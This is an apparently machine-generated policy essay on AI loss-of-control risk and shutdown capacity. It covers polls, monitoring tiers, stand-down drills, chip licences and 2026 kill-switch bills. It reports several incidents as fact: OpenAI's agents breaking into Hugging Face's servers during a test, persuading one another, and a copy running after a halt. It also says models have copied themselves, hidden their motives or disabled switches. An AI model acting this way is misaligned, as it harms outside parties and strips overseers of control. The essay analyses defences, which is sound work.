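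On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that he and other executives wanted time to keep the technology safe, and that Amodei also asked for independent auditors and common international rules. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this didn't go far enough. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he argued that companies exaggerate the need to coordinate and could stop on their own. Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more.

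Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, said in September that "the situation is still controllable, and it can be managed", and called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific", though he wants governments to regulate AI. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* quotes both Abbass and Stuart Russell, who thinks a superintelligent AI could kill people in ways they can't foresee, just as chimpanzees couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out. Russell doesn't fear this from current systems, and he expects human misuse to be the greater danger for the next year or two. His disagreement with Abbass may therefore be about future systems rather than current ones.

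Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction aren't. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University adds that making a deadly virus takes much more than a design, because the materials, temperatures and order of steps all have to be right. Khlaaf's objection is a good one against anyone who puts a date on extinction, but it doesn't apply to narrower claims about control that researchers can test, such as whether a model will accept shutdown. Xing's point is about how much damage an uncontrolled AI could do, not whether people could stop it.

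Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% in 2023, while Yampolskiy put it at 99% the next year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses guesses from across this range to build economic scenarios, without endorsing any of them. A sceptic may give a low number because he thinks control will succeed, a view shared by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary safeguards to work. He may also give one because he doubts that anyone will build a dangerous system, in which case his number doesn't show whether he thinks such a system could be controlled.

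Each side suspects the other's motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, said in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that talk of doom helps the leading companies recruit. Anthropic and OpenAI also expect to go public soon, and frightening warnings may make their products look powerful. But they also profit if people believe the products are under control. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to accuse both companies of gambling with people's lives.

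### What the public wants and expects

About 8 in 10 Americans think it is extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that people stay in control of AI, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The finding comes from a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September 2026. Interfax reports that 86% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans held this view, an unusually small gap for a question about government policy.

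Many people also expect humans to lose control of AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The survey took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the result.

It isn't clear what respondents mean by human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Some people who ask for human control may want limits on companies and criminals more than a better way to shut AI down.

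Public support for slowing AI development is strong, but it doesn't amount to a demand that developers first prove they can control AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People can want such standards without wanting work to stop until every company meets them. CBS News found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

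The answer changes when pollsters ask about superintelligence. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, commissioned the poll, which may have influenced the result. But the difference may also be real, since many people who like their chatbot don't want a machine that is smarter than everyone.

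### Decisions that don't need a consensus

Polls can't show whether AI can be controlled. Even if all 1,580 researchers surveyed had put the danger at 1%, the next model would be no easier to stop. Hanania correctly concludes from the spread of answers that outsiders have no expert consensus to rely on, but some decisions can be made without one.

As with stopping a system, the evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on how burdensome it is. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% can therefore both want an easy precaution but disagree about a burdensome one.

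In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers were split on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which costs far less than slowing the whole field. Some of them may have been thinking of false information rather than losing control of AI, but people who disagree about the chance of losing control can still agree to fund a reliable way to switch a system off.

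## Building monitoring and shutdown capacity in advance

Building shutdown capacity can take much longer than an emergency takes to unfold. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that in September 2026 he asked officials and outside experts to reconsider the idea. By late November the state still had no power to order a shutdown. That July, OpenAI's agents had gone from first accessing confidential data at Hugging Face to running their own commands on its servers in less than a day.

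Hardware changes take even longer. If a government required every new AI chip to have a built-in off switch, and owners retired a quarter of their remaining old chips each year, 42% of the old chips would still be in use after three years. So people who wait until they are sure they need a switch may get it too late.

A way to stop an AI system is worth having even if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control. Operators would still need it if a thief stole an agent's password, or if a faulty update made an agent pay the same invoice repeatedly. Suppose a company spends £1 million a year on monitoring and practising shutdowns, which would reduce the loss caused by a runaway agent from £500 million to £250 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an event is more than 0.4% a year.

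That calculation assumes that having a switch doesn't lead the company to take more risks. If the switch stops nine in ten dangerous incidents, but managers feel safe enough to run ten times as many risky agents, the company ends up with as many incidents as before. A switch that works on today's models may also fail on later ones. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that clever models can copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. I think the danger of false reassurance is a good reason to test a switch often and to avoid relying on it when deciding what to run, but not a good reason to go without one.

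### Six steps to a stop

Stopping a system safely takes six steps, and a failure at any of them can leave it running or let the problem return.

| Step | What the operator has to do | An example of failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that an agent is outside its limits | UK AISI got its first alert three days after its agents began acting against outsiders |
| Identify | Trace the activity to a particular system | OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents |
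| Decide | Have someone with authority order a stop | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test and let it continue |
| Halt | End the processes and cut off access | OpenAI needed ten days to stop everything |
| Confirm | Check that no copy is still running | OpenAI found another version four days after its final halt |
| Recover | Repair the damage and restart safely | Agents got back online about 47 hours after OpenAI rebuilt a service |

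Deciding to stop a system looks like the weakest step, since OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack and let the tests continue. Confirming that the system has stopped looks like the second weakest, because OpenAI thought it had stopped the model when it hadn't. Halting a system is fairly easy when the operator knows where it is and has decided to stop it, as Anthropic showed when it disabled Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived.

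This ranking relies heavily on one company's account of one incident. It may also make detection look more effective than it is, because undetected incidents go unreported.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Better detection can make deciding harder. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, and one of them is dangerous. The company's monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so even when it catches the dangerous run, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. They will spend nearly all their time on false alarms, and may start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

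Tiered responses help by matching the action to the strength of the evidence. The company could automatically pause the 1,000 or so flagged runs, which would interrupt about one job in a thousand, while a slower and more expensive monitor examined them. If the second monitor detects 99% of dangerous runs and clears 99% of harmless ones, it passes about ten false alarms a day to people, who can investigate that many properly. They would stop the whole service only if they found something serious.

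Together the two monitors catch 98% of dangerous runs if their errors are independent, but the errors may be correlated if both monitors read the model's written reasoning. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* reports that experts favour layers of containment, from slowing an agent down to separating parts of a network, and that some suggest using "guardian agents" to watch other agents. A guardian that runs on the same model as the agents it watches might share their faults, and they might persuade it to go along with them, as OpenAI's agents persuaded one another in July.

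OpenAI introduced its own tiered system after the July attack. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Deciding in advance to pause when in doubt matters because people might otherwise let a run continue if stopping it is expensive or embarrassing. If responders receive ten false alerts at this level a day and can clear eight in time, the rule leads to two unnecessary pauses a day.

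It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision in June. That alert was genuine, so responders following the rule should have paused the test, but they might have dismissed it as normal for a hacking test. OpenAI has also drawn up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and these might have helped more.

Fast agents can also do a lot in half an hour. At the rate OpenAI's agents read stored secrets on 19 July, they would read about 87 in that time. OpenAI eventually aims to have shutdown happen without any human involvement in severe cases.

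Automatic shutdown makes sense for a test run, because engineers can restart the run with little loss. It is riskier for a service that hospitals depend on. Anyone who learned what triggers the shutdown could also set it off on purpose to cause harm. A company could limit both problems by letting the automatic system stop only the flagged agents and leaving wider shutdowns to people.

OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach is weaker evidence than it looks. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so they may be worse at detecting the next attack than the July one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so it's hard to tell how many other alerts staff would have been dealing with that day.

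Wider coverage is probably the more important improvement, since the monitors weren't running on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI now requires monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For its Astra-class models, it also requires them whenever the model runs with tools outside training and testing.

### Advice and stand-down drills

Most organisations that use agents can't build monitors like OpenAI's, but they can limit what an agent can reach. On 20 August the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends that organisations first ask how much autonomy an agent needs. For riskier jobs, it advises running the agent in a sandbox, blocking connections by default where possible, and allowing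 only those the task requires. It also advises against relying only on the safeguards built into a model.

The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. If a password lasts an hour and an agent can't renew it, the agent can use it for at most an hour after going wrong, even if nobody notices the problem.

Organisations should also name the people responsible for running each agent and be able to halt any agent immediately. Halting an agent may mean cutting its network access, its connection to the computers that run the model, or both. Cutting the connection to the model works well unless the agent has a backup model.

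Few organisations seem to have tested whether they can shut down their AI agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, had forecast 60%. It sells data security software and so has a commercial interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would leave many organisations unprepared.

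Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. It should test the agents together, because tests of single agents can miss what several can do jointly. For example, a company could set up a copy of its accounts system and order ten agents to stand down halfway through a batch of payments. Staff would then try each agent's credentials, look for processes still running and check whether any agent had passed its unfinished work to another.

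A shutdown drill needs to test whether the model obeys the order to stop and whether the software that connects it to its tools can cut off its access. A model that recognised the drill might obey the order and later ignore a real one. But once its credentials stop working, it can't use the tools that require them, even if it recognised the drill.

Homeland Security News Wire recommends giving agents no access to any system until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. Taken literally, that would rule out using agents at all, because drills can't provide certainty. Twenty successful drills in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. A more practical rule would be to increase an agent's access as it passes more drills, and to start again whenever the developer changes the model.

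An incident could also involve several companies and governments at once. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, 2025) recommends planning in advance how to detect, escalate and contain such incidents. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, focuses more on limiting what can go wrong. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends controlling where people deploy a system, which tools and resources it can use, and what it has permission to do. People can limit all three now, without having solved alignment. These limits also make emergencies simpler, because there is less access to cut off.

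### Switches in the chips

A government could have a shutdown mechanism built into AI chips so that it can stop systems it has no access to. In one design that RAND and others have studied, a chip runs only while it holds a valid digital licence, which expires unless an authority renews it. The authority can stop the chip by withholding renewal, which requires no signal, so an AI can't keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the outside world.

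It is difficult to choose how long a licence should last. If licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, half of the chips will still be running 15 days after the authority stops renewing them, which is much too slow for an attack that lasts a weekend. Daily licences would stop every chip within a day, but a day-long fault at the licensing authority would also cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the chips.

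Someone could also steal the authority's signing key to keep forbidden chips running, or attack its computers to switch off lawful ones. If three organisations had to sign every licence, a thief would need all three keys, but an attacker could switch off lawful chips by disabling any one organisation's computers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants infrastructure that could halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this an "off switch", which includes the necessary laws and institutions as well as the technology. Governments would need to know where AI chips were, check what their owners were doing with them, and be able to make the owners stop. MIRI wants the off switch to lead to an internationally coordinated halt, but governments could build it without agreeing to use it,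 which might appeal to people who find MIRI too pessimistic.

MIRI's plan deals with models run abroad better than any national law could, since a company can't escape a worldwide rule by moving to another country. It also requires far more of governments. Rival countries would have to let inspectors into data centres that may do military work, and whoever ran the inspections could use them to hold back competitors. The narrower steps, such as recording where large numbers of chips are, would be useful even if countries never agreed on the rest.

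### The law in December 2026

None of the main American proposals had become law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Progress | Who could order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate on 16 September; House bill of the same name introduced on 24 September | The developer | If a system becomes uncontrollable |
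| Frontier Act | Introduced in the House in July | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| California's recommendations | Governor had drafted legislation by late November | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out its mechanism in the most detail. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted less time than that.

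After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection, so the bill covers the step at which OpenAI failed in July. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities.

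A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, $20 million would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the model. For a company earning $50 billion a year from its model, the same penalty would be about 15% of that daily revenue, and some managers might prefer to pay. But the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

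The bill has an important gap, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not have let the department order them stopped, although the department could argue that breaking into another company's servers was no longer part of the test. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which may explain the gap.

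The department also couldn't issue an order based only on a credible warning, because an incident would have to occur first. The definition includes hiding from a monitor and interfering with a shutdown, so the department wouldn't have to wait for physical harm. The Frontier Act would allow earlier action. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to track agents and verify who built them, which would make it easier to work out whose agent has to be stopped.

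Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass the bill quickly. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

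The size thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act largely address Paul's worry about small medical programs. But a prescription program that ran on a covered model would still stop working when the model did. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that shutdowns ordered too readily could disrupt businesses overnight and cause economic harm. The House bill would have Homeland Security consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, though an earlier version would be a good substitute only if it didn't have the same fault.

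In California, Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations by 16 November but did not require anyone to install a kill switch. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the resulting report proposes letting state officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its guidance.

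Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes California's proposed shutdown power as several layers of intervention rather than a single switch. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. I think this requirement is the most useful part of the plan, because it would reveal a faulty shutdown mechanism before an emergency.

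Auditors judging those demonstrations may be reluctant to fail AI companies they depend on for work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The recommendations therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

In late November, Newsom said he wanted legislators to pass his draft within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due to return on 7 December. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that it lacked proper safeguards and monitoring. If he wins, companies may have a strong reason to prepare even without a new law.

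Britain rejected a kill-switch amendment, and the NCSC's recommendations are only advice. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its requirement that overseers be able to interrupt a high-risk system does not apply yet. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers are better suited to a fault that officials have weeks to consider than to an attack already under way.

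### Who should hold the switch

The company that runs a model can usually act fastest and knows most about it, but also loses the most money if the model is shut down. A government doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it may know little about the system and could use the power to shut it down to punish a company it dislikes.

The US government can already force the withdrawal of an AI system without a kill-switch law and without giving detailed reasons, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Such a law could restrain officials as well as empower them, for instance by making them justify each order. The House bill would require Homeland Security to explain its decision to Congress.

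Within 48 hours, the company could ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force until then, so the company could lose a week of business to a mistaken or spiteful order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. California's plan would let a developer seek a temporary injunction, which might be quicker. Some delay is hard to avoid, because an order that a company could suspend by objecting would be useless in an emergency.

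Requiring several people to agree to a shutdown protects against abuse but makes it more likely that nobody stops a dangerous system. Suppose each of three officials would recognise a real emergency 90% of the time and has a 1% chance of ordering an unnecessary shutdown in a given year. If their judgments are independent and any one of them can act alone, they will act in 99.9% of real emergencies, with about a 3% chance of an unnecessary shutdown each year. If all three have to agree, unnecessary shutdowns almost disappear, but the officials will fail to act in 27% of real emergencies. It therefore seems sensible to let one person order a brief pause and require more people to agree before extending it.

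Under California's proposal, the developer acts first and the state steps in only if the developer can't or won't contain the danger. This division is reasonable, but it depends on the state finding out in time. Even with a 48-hour reporting deadline, officials could be unaware of an attack for most of a weekend, so the developer would still have to make the early decisions.

None of these authorities can do much about a model that is already running on machines they can't find. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". The House bill mainly covers companies that offer their models through a hosted service, so it might not apply to a developer that only publishes weights for download. Homeland Security could take such releases into account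 when it updates the definitions. But an order issued after a release couldn't recall copies already downloaded, so a law meant to stop dangerous open-weight models would have to let officials act before developers publish them.
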